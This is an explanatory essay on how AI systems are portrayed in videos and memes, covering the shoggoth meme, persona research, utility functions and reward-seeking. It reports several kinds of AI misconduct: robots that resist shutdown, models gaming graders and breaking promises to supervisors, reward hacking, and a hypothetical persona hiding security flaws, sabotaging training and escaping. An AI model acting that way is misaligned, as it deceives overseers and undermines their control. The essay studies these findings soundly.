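Two experiments in the review had different results on whether people trust uncanny faces less. Mathur and Reichling asked people how much of a virtual $100 they would entrust to robots after seeing only pictures of their faces. People entrusted less to robots whose faces fell in the uncanny valley. But Kim compared cartoonish and hyper-realistic avatars in a study of 119 people, who found the realistic ones more uncanny but no less trustworthy.

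In 42 of the 53 studies that Alipour and colleagues reviewed, people only looked at or listened to prepared material such as pictures, videos or transcripts. That makes the studies less useful for learning how people treat a robot in the room, but more relevant to video. However, the review covered trust in the character itself, and a viewer could distrust an eerie robot and still believe everything the narrator says about it.

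The uncanny valley is a minor concern for most animated explainers, because a flat cartoon robot doesn't look nearly human enough to produce the effect. It matters more for a realistic digital face, where glowing eyes would create the kind of mismatch that seems to unsettle people.

### Mistake or malice

The lewd GPT-2 in the Rational Animations script is a good test of both stock characters because the event it depicts involved neither a villain nor a clumsy robot. In 2019, OpenAI was using RLHF to make GPT-2's writing more acceptable. The script calls the model in training the "Apprentice". A "Values Coach" predicts how highly human raters would score each piece of writing, and a "Coherence Coach" checks that it reads like real text. Training was supposed to push the Apprentice towards a high value of *V* + *C*, where *V* and *C* are the two coaches' scores.

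One night a researcher changed the code and, in the script's reconstruction, probably deleted a minus sign. (OpenAI has never published the exact details.) The error reversed the coherence score, turning the total into *V* − *C*, and then reversed the total as well:

−(*V* − *C*) = *C* − *V*

Training now rewarded fluent text that human raters would hate. The raters gave very low scores to sexually explicit writing, so the Apprentice produced more and more of it, and by morning it was writing almost nothing else.

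"Dark Coach of Pure Evil" is a funny name for −*V*, and the narrator explains the typo clearly enough that few viewers will take the villain literally. But viewers who forget the explanation will remember a malicious character rather than a sign error. A wide-eyed Apprentice would mislead in the opposite way, because it would look like an innocent pupil who had misunderstood the lesson, when it had actually learned what the faulty code rewarded. Having its eyes suddenly turn red would also be misleading, because it changed gradually over many rounds of training.

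The general argument about misalignment doesn't depend on malice or clumsiness. A guest on Clearer Thinking argued that a very intelligent system with almost any goal will by default "disempower any other intelligent things" in its way. When the host asked why people couldn't simply turn it off, he began with the example of a robot told to fetch coffee as fast as possible. The robot can't fetch coffee if it is off, so even if it hates no one and understands the word "coffee", it has a reason to keep people away from the switch.

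The problem is that stopping people from using the switch is useful even for an ordinary goal, but that robot's appearance may lead viewers to miss this. If it is small and round, they may see an eager helper that got carried away and conclude that its owner should have given clearer instructions. If it has a red eye, they may conclude that somebody built an evil robot and that sensible companies should build nice ones.

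Even without a robot on screen, viewers may not see indifference. A commenter on *RA x ControlAI video* objected to the narrator's comparison of human extinction to the extinctions humans have caused. The commenter thought the line and its animation relied on humans having been "ignorant and selfish enough" to hunt buffalo and passenger pigeons. Hunting is deliberate killing, so if the animation brought hunting to mind, it undercut a script meant to describe harm without any wish to kill.

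Some campaigners want humanoid robots out of pictures of AI altogether. An animator who keeps one can show it planning competently, which should make its behaviour harder to dismiss as a blunder. If Küster and colleagues are right about surprising abilities, viewers will notice the planning whatever the robot looks like. Keeping the robot's face the same throughout would avoid suggesting that it has turned evil. For example, it could have the same round blue eyes when it hides the off switch as when it brings its owner coffee.

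## What does the tentacled monster with a smiling mask say about a language model?

The shoggoth meme depicts a language model as a tentacled, many-eyed monster holding up a small smiling mask. It combines the friendliness of a cute robot with the threat of a red-eyed one by putting a friendly mask in front of a threatening body. The meme began as a reply on Twitter (now X) and soon became a teaching aid. The Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023), which reprints part of a New York Times article, describes an AI executive in San Francisco who had a shoggoth on his laptop and called it "the most important meme in A.I."

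### Lovecraft's servants

Shoggoths come from *At the Mountains of Madness*, a short horror novel written by H. P. Lovecraft in 1931. Explorers in Antarctica find the ruined city of an alien species, the Elder Things, who had bred the shoggoths as servants. A typical shoggoth is a 15-foot mass of black slime with no fixed shape, which forms eyes and limbs as needed. The Elder Things used hypnosis to make shoggoths build cities, but over millions of years some of the creatures developed minds of their own and rebelled. The Elder Things put down the revolt but kept the shoggoths because they could no longer manage without the labour. When the explorers arrive, shoggoths still live in the abandoned city and clumsily copy their makers' art and voices.

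The essay *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think* calls shoggoths "mimics by nature" and observes that Lovecraft gives no motive for their revolt. On that reading, they had no secret plan; they played whatever role their masters gave them and eventually stopped obeying. The meme, however, usually brings to mind a creature with a settled mind of its own that hides behind a mask.

### From a dog-slug to a diagram

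People were comparing AI with shoggoths years before chatbots became popular. In 2015 Google researchers released DeepDream, a program that exaggerates the patterns an image-recognition network detects in a picture. Before the release, one of its images leaked onto Reddit. It showed a slimy blend of animals with too many eyes. Users nicknamed it "puppyslug", and one commenter asked whether the computer had created a shoggoth. The commenter was describing the picture, and nobody was yet calling the network itself a monster.

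For *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, Goujon and Ricci searched X for posts that mentioned shoggoths together with AI terms. After cleaning the 2,520 results, they had 1,271 posts and 630 images from February 2014 to January 2024. They mapped the images by visual similarity, which produced 16 groups, and read press articles, blogs and forums to work out what people meant by the images.

The masked version dates from 30 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out. One user had written that humans couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and had modified it to make it understandable. A user called TetraspaceWest replied with two crude black-and-white creatures drawn in Microsoft Paint. The left one had the label "GPT-3". The right one, "GPT-3 + RLHF", was almost identical but had a smiley-face mask on one tentacle. Several variants followed within weeks:

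- In mid-January 2023 a user called janus gave the masked creature a speech bubble: "I simply exhibit the behaviors that were engineered into my programming by my creators."
- On 26 January TetraspaceWest posted a colour version, with a greenish body and a yellow mask, to mark a blog post about language models by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander.
- On 5 February a user called anthrupad posted a far more elaborate monster, with arrows linking its parts to stages of training.
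- On 22 February Elon Musk posted a version that collected 72,000 likes before he deleted it, according to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*.

Goujon and Ricci found that before December 2022 people mostly made the comparison because of how AI images looked. Posts multiplied from February 2023 and then gradually declined, apart from a brief rise when the New York Times article came out. Goujon and Ricci distinguish two uses of the meme. Some people use it to show that they belong to the group that gets the joke, which explains the stickers, mugs and soft toys. Others use it to explain how language models work, as Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, did with anthrupad's drawing in a series of posts that drew nearly 700,000 views. The study is a good record of what people posted, but Goujon and Ricci didn't ask anyone what they had learned about AI from the drawing.

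### Which part is which

Anthrupad's labels match the monster to the usual way of building a chatbot. The second and third stages together are called *post-training*.

| Part of the monster | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The huge body | Unsupervised learning | The model learns to predict an enormous quantity of text and becomes a base model |
| A small human face | Supervised fine-tuning | The model learns to imitate example conversations with a good assistant |
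| The smiley | RLHF, labelled "cherry on top" | Human ratings strengthen some answers and weaken others |

The cherry refers to a 2016 comparison by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who likened learning to a cake. Unsupervised learning is most of the cake, supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. Their sizes reflect how much information each involves, so the smiley is small because RLHF supplies little information compared with a large part of the internet. A viewer who doesn't know about the cake will probably think the smiley is small because RLHF changes little, which is a separate claim.

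The mask's size relative to the monster is also out of date, because post-training, which the mask represents, grew substantially during 2025. In his course lecture *What's With the Shoggoths?*, Lambert considers the meme stronger than ever and thinks it is now less about RLHF than about how little anyone understands these models.

### Four claims in one drawing

Someone who takes the masked shoggoth seriously could come away with any of these beliefs:

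1. The base model is alien.
2. Training changes only the surface.
3. One hidden being lies beneath the mask.
4. That being is hostile.

TetraspaceWest, who drew the monster, explained that the shoggoth "represents something that thinks in a way that humans don't understand", according to New York Times excerpts that O'Toole (2024) posted to a mailing list about American English in *Meme in AI*. The drawing also seems intended to suggest that RLHF merely masks an alien model. *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think* at first described the drawing as satirizing that idea, but its author changed the wording after a reader objected that TetraspaceWest agreed with it.

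The third claim is harder to attribute. The drawing gives each model one body, but it is hard to draw a monster without one, and TetraspaceWest's explanation doesn't settle the question. On the fourth claim, the artist told the newspaper that the comparison didn't necessarily mean the model was evil or sentient, though viewers may still see ill will. O'Toole took the creatures to be indifferent to people, but he also thought the mask let them "pretend to care about humans", which implies intent.

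### Is the base model alien?

A base model learns from human writing, so it would be odd if it contained nothing human. According to Goujon and Ricci, the "truth" humans supposedly couldn't accept in the original exchange was that GPT-3 is a mirror.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how three trained models represent characters. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, including consultant, ghost and pirate, and averaged the numbers the network computed internally while playing each role. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober ones, such as evaluators and consultants. The default assistant was 0.03 from the sober end on a scale from 0 to 1.

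One of the three, Gemma 2 27B, has a public base version whose map of characters was nearly identical. In the base model, the same direction favoured helpful human types such as consultants and coaches, so the assistant resembles people the model had read about before it was trained to be polite. However, the researchers ran the base model on text that the trained model had written, so the result shows that a base model can tell these characters apart when it reads them, but not that it would play them in the same way.

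*Whether, Not Which* (2026) found similar evidence for emotion. Simple classifiers could detect emotional content in base models' internal activity as accurately as in that of the same models after further training.

But models make mistakes that no person would. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions models that can do advanced mathematics but state that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered no, then apologised and said yes. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, attribute such errors to a model that is trying to portray a humanlike assistant but isn't able to do it well. Similarly, a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C will give that belief to a character who ought to know better.

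This explanation is plausible, but it is consistent with part of TetraspaceWest's point. The artist's claim was about how the model thinks, and a system can process human concepts in a very unhuman way. Marks and colleagues also warn that the patterns researchers can recognise inside a model may be disproportionately humanlike. So a base model may still work in an alien way, even though "alien" is a poor description of what it has learned.

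### Does training change only the surface?

Several findings suggest that post-training leaves most of a model unchanged. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that post-trained models store facts in the same places as their base models and represent truth in almost the same way, although they represent refusal differently. Marks and colleagues cite a comparison in which under 1% of the internal features identified were specific to the post-trained model. A post-trained model can also behave like a base model when its input doesn't look like a chat. Given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated them as part of a programmer's notebook file and completed the file.

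But even a few changes can be deep. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether six base models and their post-trained versions could tell if German texts were written by a human or an AI. Classifiers that read the models' internal activity separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Laubrock scored the answers with *d′*, the difference between the average evidence for the two kinds of text, measured in standard deviations. A score of 0 is guessing, and a negative score means the ranking is backwards. Post-training lowered *d′* by 0.34 on average.

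To find where the damage was, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another. This was possible for two models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. In both, the change came from the early layers, where the network starts processing the text. If post-training only added a mask, the change would be in the late layers, which produce the answer. On a different task, judging whether statements containing a negation were true, post-training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. These tasks are narrow and provide little evidence about a model's values, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training only adds politeness to an otherwise unchanged mind.

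An experiment by Marks and colleagues bears more directly on values. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a *user*, who said a coin toss would decide which of two tasks to assign. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message broke off at "it came up", and the model had to continue it. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, the trained model strongly favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred. The base model usually gave that result a probability near 50%.

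The assistant wasn't speaking in that text, so its preferences should not have affected the coin if they were only a mask. Someone who believes in the shoggoth could reply that the creature itself now has preferences. That may be true, but in this test the creature's preferences were the same as the mask's.

### Is there one creature underneath?

The main alternative to the hidden-monster reading comes from "Simulators", an essay that janus, who later added the speech bubble, published in September 2022, slightly before the drawing appeared. Earlier writers on AI risk had pictured an advanced AI as an agent with goals, an oracle that answers questions or a genie that carries out orders. In Lambert's summary, janus thought a base model was instead a *simulator* of the text it learned from. On this view, the characters in its output are *simulacra*, and none of them is the model's true self.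 If it continues a courtroom scene, it will write the judge's lines as readily as the defendant's.

Scott Alexander applied this idea to RLHF in the blog post for which the colour version of the drawing was made. Punishing the simulator for producing bad characters leads it to produce good ones, until it produces only one, the helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

A model that learns to predict text well should also learn about speakers, because working out who is speaking makes the next words easier to predict. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Post-training then builds the assistant from fragments of many personas, possibly including values that nobody meant it to have.

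Marks and colleagues develop this into the *persona selection model*, in which the model learns many characters from text, and post-training selects and refines one. They are unsure whether anything in the system besides that character has goals, and describe a range of possibilities. In the "operating system" view, the network runs the assistant much as a computer runs a program, and has no aims of its own. In the "masked shoggoth" view, the network plays the assistant for its own reasons and could stop. In an intermediate view, a simple "router" chooses among characters.

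A router that switches between characters could mislead people even if none of the characters lies. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob honestly doesn't know about them, but the user still gets a false impression of what the system knows, and questioning either character about their motives would not reveal why.

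Lu and colleagues came close to removing the mask by altering the models' internal activity to push it away from the assistant end of the map. A small push made the models more likely to take on other characters completely and stop identifying as AIs. A larger one often produced a mystical, theatrical style. One of the 275 roles was "eldritch", a favourite word of Lovecraft's. In Qwen 3 32B, it was among the five roles least like the assistant, along with the poet, pirate, comedian and leviathan. Here the monster was another role the model could play. But a language model can only answer in words, and researchers can match almost any words to some character, so the experiment can't rule out something other than a character behind them.

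In March 2023, a reader of the forum LessWrong asked why there should be a real shoggoth and not "masks all the way down". Another replied that he had always assumed there were only masks, and that this was why the monster had so many eyes. The writer Gwern objected that masks don't compute, so something beneath them has to do the acting. That is clearly true, but the arithmetic that does the acting need not want anything.

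*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) complicates both pictures. It reports that trained models, unlike base models, can recognise when they are producing a text themselves, and it concludes that if a trained model has a self, that self is the assistant. This counts against a simple version of the simulator view, which might suggest that all the characters are equal. It also seems to link any self the model has to the smiling mask rather than to the monster beneath it.

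The best argument for a hidden agent is that goal-seeking can develop without a human character. Networks other than language models have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, without human games to copy. Marks and colleagues accept that much heavier post-training might produce such goal-seeking in a language model. They add that the persona model didn't seem to them to predict behaviour any worse during 2025, but this is their impression, and their employer sells an assistant. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask?* also leaves open whether the assistant accounts for everything the system does.

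### Is it hostile?

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when a model trained to do one narrow bad thing starts behaving badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. This looks at first like proof of a hostile creature.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated and extended the experiment. They trained copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, or on bad advice about health, cars, law and other subjects. They asked 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and counted the answers that were malicious or encouraged crime. These made up 17.7% of answers after training on insecure code and 61.5% after training on subtly wrong health advice.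 Training on correct code or advice did not have this effect. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice that, when asked for quick ways to make money, began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

According to the meme, the training knocked the mask off. The persona explanation is that a person who gives dangerous advice about brakes is probably malicious or joking, so the training strengthened characters like that. There are four reasons to prefer it:

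- Wang and colleagues found an internal feature that was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In ordinary text, the feature responded most to quotations from morally dubious people, including a war criminal and a villain in fan fiction. They called it the "toxic persona".
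- A version of GPT-4o without safety training was not broadly malicious. It scored 7%, because of a few specific failings such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. If safety training were hiding a hostile being, this model should have been much worse. It had still learned to be helpful, however, so it was not a bare base model.
- When the user explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code doesn't make the model broadly misaligned, as Marks and colleagues point out. Writing bad code on request is no sign of a bad character.
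- The effect was easy to reverse. Another 120 examples of secure code brought the 17.7% down to 0.1%.

A language model that confesses to a sinister goal may be repeating a familiar story. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which mentioned not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". This is the stock example of a runaway AI's goal. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that Claude's training rewarded making paperclips, so the model seems to have given the secret goal that a fictional AI would have.

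None of this makes the models safe. In one of Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from its assistant persona while talking to a distressed user and encouraged suicidal thoughts. Those words could do the same harm to a real user whether they came from a monster or a badly chosen character. Wang and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, though they did not become broadly malicious.

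People who like the monster tend to defend it as a reminder to be wary, whether or not the creature is hostile. A member of the team that runs LessWrong, commenting on *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, explained that the team says "I asked shoggoth" to remind themselves that they are dealing with something alien that they don't fundamentally understand or trust, whereas "I asked Claude" encourages them to think of a person. A commenter on Know Your Meme insisted that the drawings were "entirely unironic attempts to communicate what these systems are". Saying "I asked shoggoth" is a reasonable habit for people who use the models every day and know what the name leaves out, but a newcomer who sees only tentacles may conclude that researchers have found a monster.

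### Sydney and Omega

In 2023 a pre-release version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Kevin Roose, the New York Times columnist who later wrote about the meme, that it wanted to be "free" and "alive". It called itself Sydney, threatened some users and tried to break up Roose's marriage. *Behold the AI shoggoth*, by Farrell and Shalizi, recounts that a friend in the industry congratulated Roose on "glimpsing the shoggoth". But the chatbot's behavior was remarkably like human melodrama, not obviously the work of an alien mind. Farrell and Shalizi think language models do resemble shoggoths, but that markets and bureaucracies are much older examples.

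Rational Animations' 2025 video, *How misaligned AI personas lead to human extinction*, treats Sydney as a persona. The script never mentions a shoggoth. Robert Miles, the narrator, explains that models learn to act like a nice assistant, "but that's not the only persona they learn". His other example is DAN, a brazen character that users could bring out in ChatGPT with a long prompt.

The video then presents a hypothetical model, Omega, that is better than people at everything they do on a computer. The company that built it runs many copies to help its researchers write code. Most behave as the helpful Omega-L, but some develop a harmful persona, Omega-W. Those copies behave well at first to avoid being shut down, and hide security flaws in the code until they control the company's computers. They can then sabotage the next model's training, copy themselves to other servers and corrupt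 AIs that already run banks and supply chains. Miles stresses that many things have to go wrong for this to happen, including a reckless race between companies.

The depiction of Omega-L and Omega-W is closer to the research than the meme is. They are the same network, so neither is the true self hidden behind the other, and both can be active at once on different machines. A single monster with a single mask can't show that. But the narrator returns to the meme's picture by saying that Omega-W might "display its true nature once it can't be stopped". This makes Omega-W sound like the monster behind the mask, when it is supposed to be one persona among several.

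The weakest step is how Omega-W appears. In the script, it emerges while researchers are using Omega for their work, much of it coding. Lu and colleagues found that coding and other well-defined tasks kept models in their assistant persona, while emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature drew them out of it. They tested much weaker models than Omega, but their results suggest that programming work is unlikely to bring out a persona like Sydney. The story would be more convincing if Omega-W came from flawed training data, as the malicious versions of GPT-4o did.

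## What do goal meters and utility counters get right and wrong?

A goal meter is a number, bar or dial that rises as an AI gets more of what it wants. The convention suits stories such as the one about the stamp-collecting machine, which turns everything within reach into stamps. A counter has no face, so it can show a system causing harm without any sign of malice. It also implies the strong claim that the AI wants one thing and that somebody could read off how much of it the AI has.

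### What the number means

A utility function scores single outcomes, but most actions could lead to several, so an agent that follows one has to weigh the outcomes by how likely they are. The *expected utility* of an action is that weighted average:

U(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* is an outcome, P(o | a) is the chance of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and u(o) is the outcome's utility. The Σ means adding up P(o | a) × u(o) for all possible outcomes. An *expected utility maximiser* takes the action with the highest total.

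Suppose a machine values only paperclips. Action A makes 100 paperclips for certain. Action B has an even chance of making 300 or none, and destroys a house either way.

U(A) = 1 × 100 = 100

U(B) = 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 0 = 150

The machine chooses B because its utility function doesn't count the house. It may know that the house will be destroyed, and it has no hostility toward the people who live there. If the function also subtracted more than 50 for a destroyed house, the machine would choose A. Counters are best at showing this kind of omission, because viewers can watch the number climb while something it doesn't count disappears.

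However, a counter in a video would probably show paperclips made so far rather than expected utility. The machine that chooses B ends up with none half the time. A viewer who sees the counter at zero will think the machine made a mistake, when by its own standard it chose correctly and was unlucky. To explain the choice, an animator would need to show a forecast for each action before the machine acts.

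The height of a meter is also misleading. If you double every utility and add 10, A scores 210 and B scores 310, but the machine behaves as before. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that any two utility scales for the same preferences under uncertainty can differ in this way, by a positive multiplier and an added constant. The scale therefore has no natural zero or top. The paperclip machine has as much reason to make its billionth paperclip as its first, but a bar that is 90% full suggests it is nearly satisfied.

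### A wish machine without a mind

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a Rational Animations video adapted from an essay by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, shows that something can pursue a goal without having a mind. Its example is the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that doesn't plan or understand anything but resets time unless a chosen result occurs. If you set it to "heads" and toss a coin, it resets time whenever the coin lands tails, so you only ever see heads.

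In the story, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you wish for her to be as far from it as possible. The building explodes and flings her body away.

Suppose, for example, that the farther your mother ends up from the building, the more likely the pump is to keep that run.

| What happens | Chance without the pump | Chance of surviving the reset | Product | Chance with the pump |
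|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.00095 | about 15% |
| Somebody carries her out | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00040 | about 6% |
| An explosion throws her far away | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.00500 | about 79% |

The products add up to 0.00635, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The pump would go through about 157 runs on average before keeping one. In the run it keeps, the most likely result is an accident that originally had a one in a hundred chance, although nothing in the device represents an explosion.

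Adding the condition that she must be alive doesn't make the wish safe. Suppose the pump now resets every run in which she dies, which rules out staying inside and almost all of the explosions. There might still be one chance in a thousand that the blast throws her clear, alive but terribly injured. With the same 0.5 chance of surviving the reset, that comes to 0.0005, against 0.0004 for the rescue, so the pump gives you the injured mother 56% of the time. The wish would stay dangerous however many conditions you added, unless you could specify everything you care about.

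The pump is a good way to explain why a goal can be harmful without being hostile, but a worse guide to how present-day AI systems get their goals. The pump's user typed in the wish and could at least check what it was. Nobody types a goal into a language model's network, so after training the developers have to work out what goals it ended up with.

### Four meanings of one meter

A meter labelled "what the AI wants" could stand for any of these:

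- what the designers intended the system to do
- the reward used in training
- a goal that the system learned
- a summary by an outside observer, who has fitted a utility function to its choices

The designers' intention, the reward, the goal an observer attributes to the model and any goal the model has learned can all differ. In the GPT-2 accident, OpenAI wanted acceptable prose, but the reward favoured the opposite. An observer might have said that the model wanted obscenity, though it is unclear whether it had learned a goal at all. A single meter climbing overnight would have hidden the gap between intention and reward that caused the episode.

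A reward can also differ from what its designers intended even when nobody has made a typing error. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. A shop that wants happy customers might reward its telephone agent for short calls, since happy customers tend to hang up quickly. The agent could then earn a high reward by hanging up on everybody. The best-known examples of this problem are game-playing agents that run up their score without playing the game properly.

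An observer's summary is different again, because the number may exist only in the observer's notes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked language models how likely a patient was to have a disease, and separately asked them to diagnose the patient or defer the decision. They then calculated which costs would best explain the diagnoses. To see how this works, ignore deferral and suppose that a model calls a patient ill whenever it puts the chance of illness above 20%. At exactly 20%, the two possible errors must look equally bad:

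0.2 × cost of missing an illness = 0.8 × cost of a false alarm

The model acts as if missing an illness were four times as bad as a false alarm. Only this ratio affects its diagnoses, so penalties of 4 and 1 produce the same results as penalties of 400 and 100.

Yamin and colleagues found that models were fairly, though far from perfectly, consistent with the costs inferred for them. When asked to state their own costs, all the models had trouble doing so accurately. An animator could reasonably show these costs as two weights on a scale that a researcher has drawn, but putting them on a dial inside the machine would suggest that the machine consults them.

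### Does a trained system want its reward?

Explainers often use "reward" and "goal" interchangeably. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued against this in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computation led to a high score, and that computation need not involve the score.

Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. If people reward an agent for eating pizza, a reward optimizer would rather have the reward and no pizza, while an agent that had learned to like pizza would choose the pizza even without the reward.

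The essay covers training methods that adjust a network after scoring its behaviour. It applies less neatly to programs that do use a score to choose their actions, for example by looking several moves ahead and picking the branch with the best predicted reward.

Turner's argument has held up well against some common objections. *Reward hacking*, which people often cite against it, doesn't show that a model cares about reward. A model that scores well without doing what its designers meant, such as by writing code that only passes the tests, may only have learned a trick that worked. When Anthropic researchers nudged Claude step by step towards editing its own reward function, it did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

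But Turner has dropped one of his original arguments, that an agent would form its goals before it learned what reward was and so would be unlikely to make reward its goal. Language models have already been trained on text about reward, graders and reinforcement learning by the time this stage of training begins, so it could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

There is now evidence that this happens. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, written for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report that during some of its training for capability, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reasoned more and more about how its tasks were graded or monitored. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, examines whether their transcripts show this. It also quotes their statements that successful reward hacking remained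 very low and that such reasoning isn't harmful in itself.

A model can also mention a grader without acting on that thought, or act on the thought without mentioning it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore tested how models behaved when their beliefs about the grader were changed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents, because a capable model might suspect a test if the grader's preferences were simply put in the prompt. One copy read that OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while the company's leaders wanted honesty, and the other read the reverse.

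Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that they needed to finish their coding task. The researchers ran this experiment on versions of o3 saved early and late in a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
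| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to do that. Believing that honesty would score well was enough to make it keep its promises. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

The researchers also tested morally neutral questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader when it disagreed with users or with OpenAI's leaders. When users and leaders disagreed with each other, the models' choices changed much less. This makes it unlikely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

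This is a serious problem for the view that trained systems won't seek reward. It fits better with Turner's more basic point that reward isn't automatically the goal, since the early version had also been trained with rewards but cared much less about the grader.

The promise test also doesn't match the pizza test, because using the forbidden tool both finished the task and pleased the grader. A closer match is a transcript in which the user asked for an odd number, hidden notes showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model followed the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript because it was striking. In a wider set of tests designed to tempt the model, the two o3 versions aimed their final action at pleasing the grader in 39% to 42% of cases, which is often but hardly "reliably".

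The trend comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks, but other models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, which found that the model internally distinguished between tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

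An ordinary goal meter would poorly depict even a reward-seeking model. The late version of o3 acted on a guess about what some grader would approve of, and that guess changed with the setting. A model might try to satisfy users in conversation and graders in programming tasks. After public release there may be no grader, and so no number for the meter to show.

### Do language models have a utility function?

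In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues make the best-known case that language models have something like a meter. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options swapped, because models often favour whichever comes first.

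They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. Models don't always answer the same way, so each outcome got an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much its utility wobbles. The chance of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the standard function that turns a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If *x* has an average of 1.0, *y* has an average of 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 0.6 and the model should choose *x* about 73% of the time. A model's preferences are coherent if one set of utilities predicts most of its choices, including choices that weren't used to calculate those utilities.

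Larger models were more coherent. One test was how often their preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring a parrot to a kite, a kite to a canoe and a canoe to a parrot. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Their ratings of gambles also came closer to the expected utility formula.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models gave their highest-utility answer just over 60% of the time. The researchers took this as evidence that models use their utilities to make decisions, but a utility meter would still have predicted the wrong answer almost 40% of the time.

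The most alarming results were the exchange rates. For each kind of good, the researchers fitted a curve, U(N) = *a* ln(N) + *b*, where N is the quantity, and found what quantities of two goods had equal utility. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as 10 in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. The researchers noted that the model might deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly.

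### Preferences that don't make a model try harder

These findings come mostly from hypothetical questions with one-letter answers. People's stated preferences often differ from their behaviour, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that researchers have found the same in language models. A model could rank parrots above kites every time without the ranking affecting anything else it does.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first measured preferences in the same way, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of choices held back for checking. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition in which, according to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Sometimes the model ranked this outcome highly, such as saving people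 of a nationality it favoured, and sometimes it ranked the outcome low.

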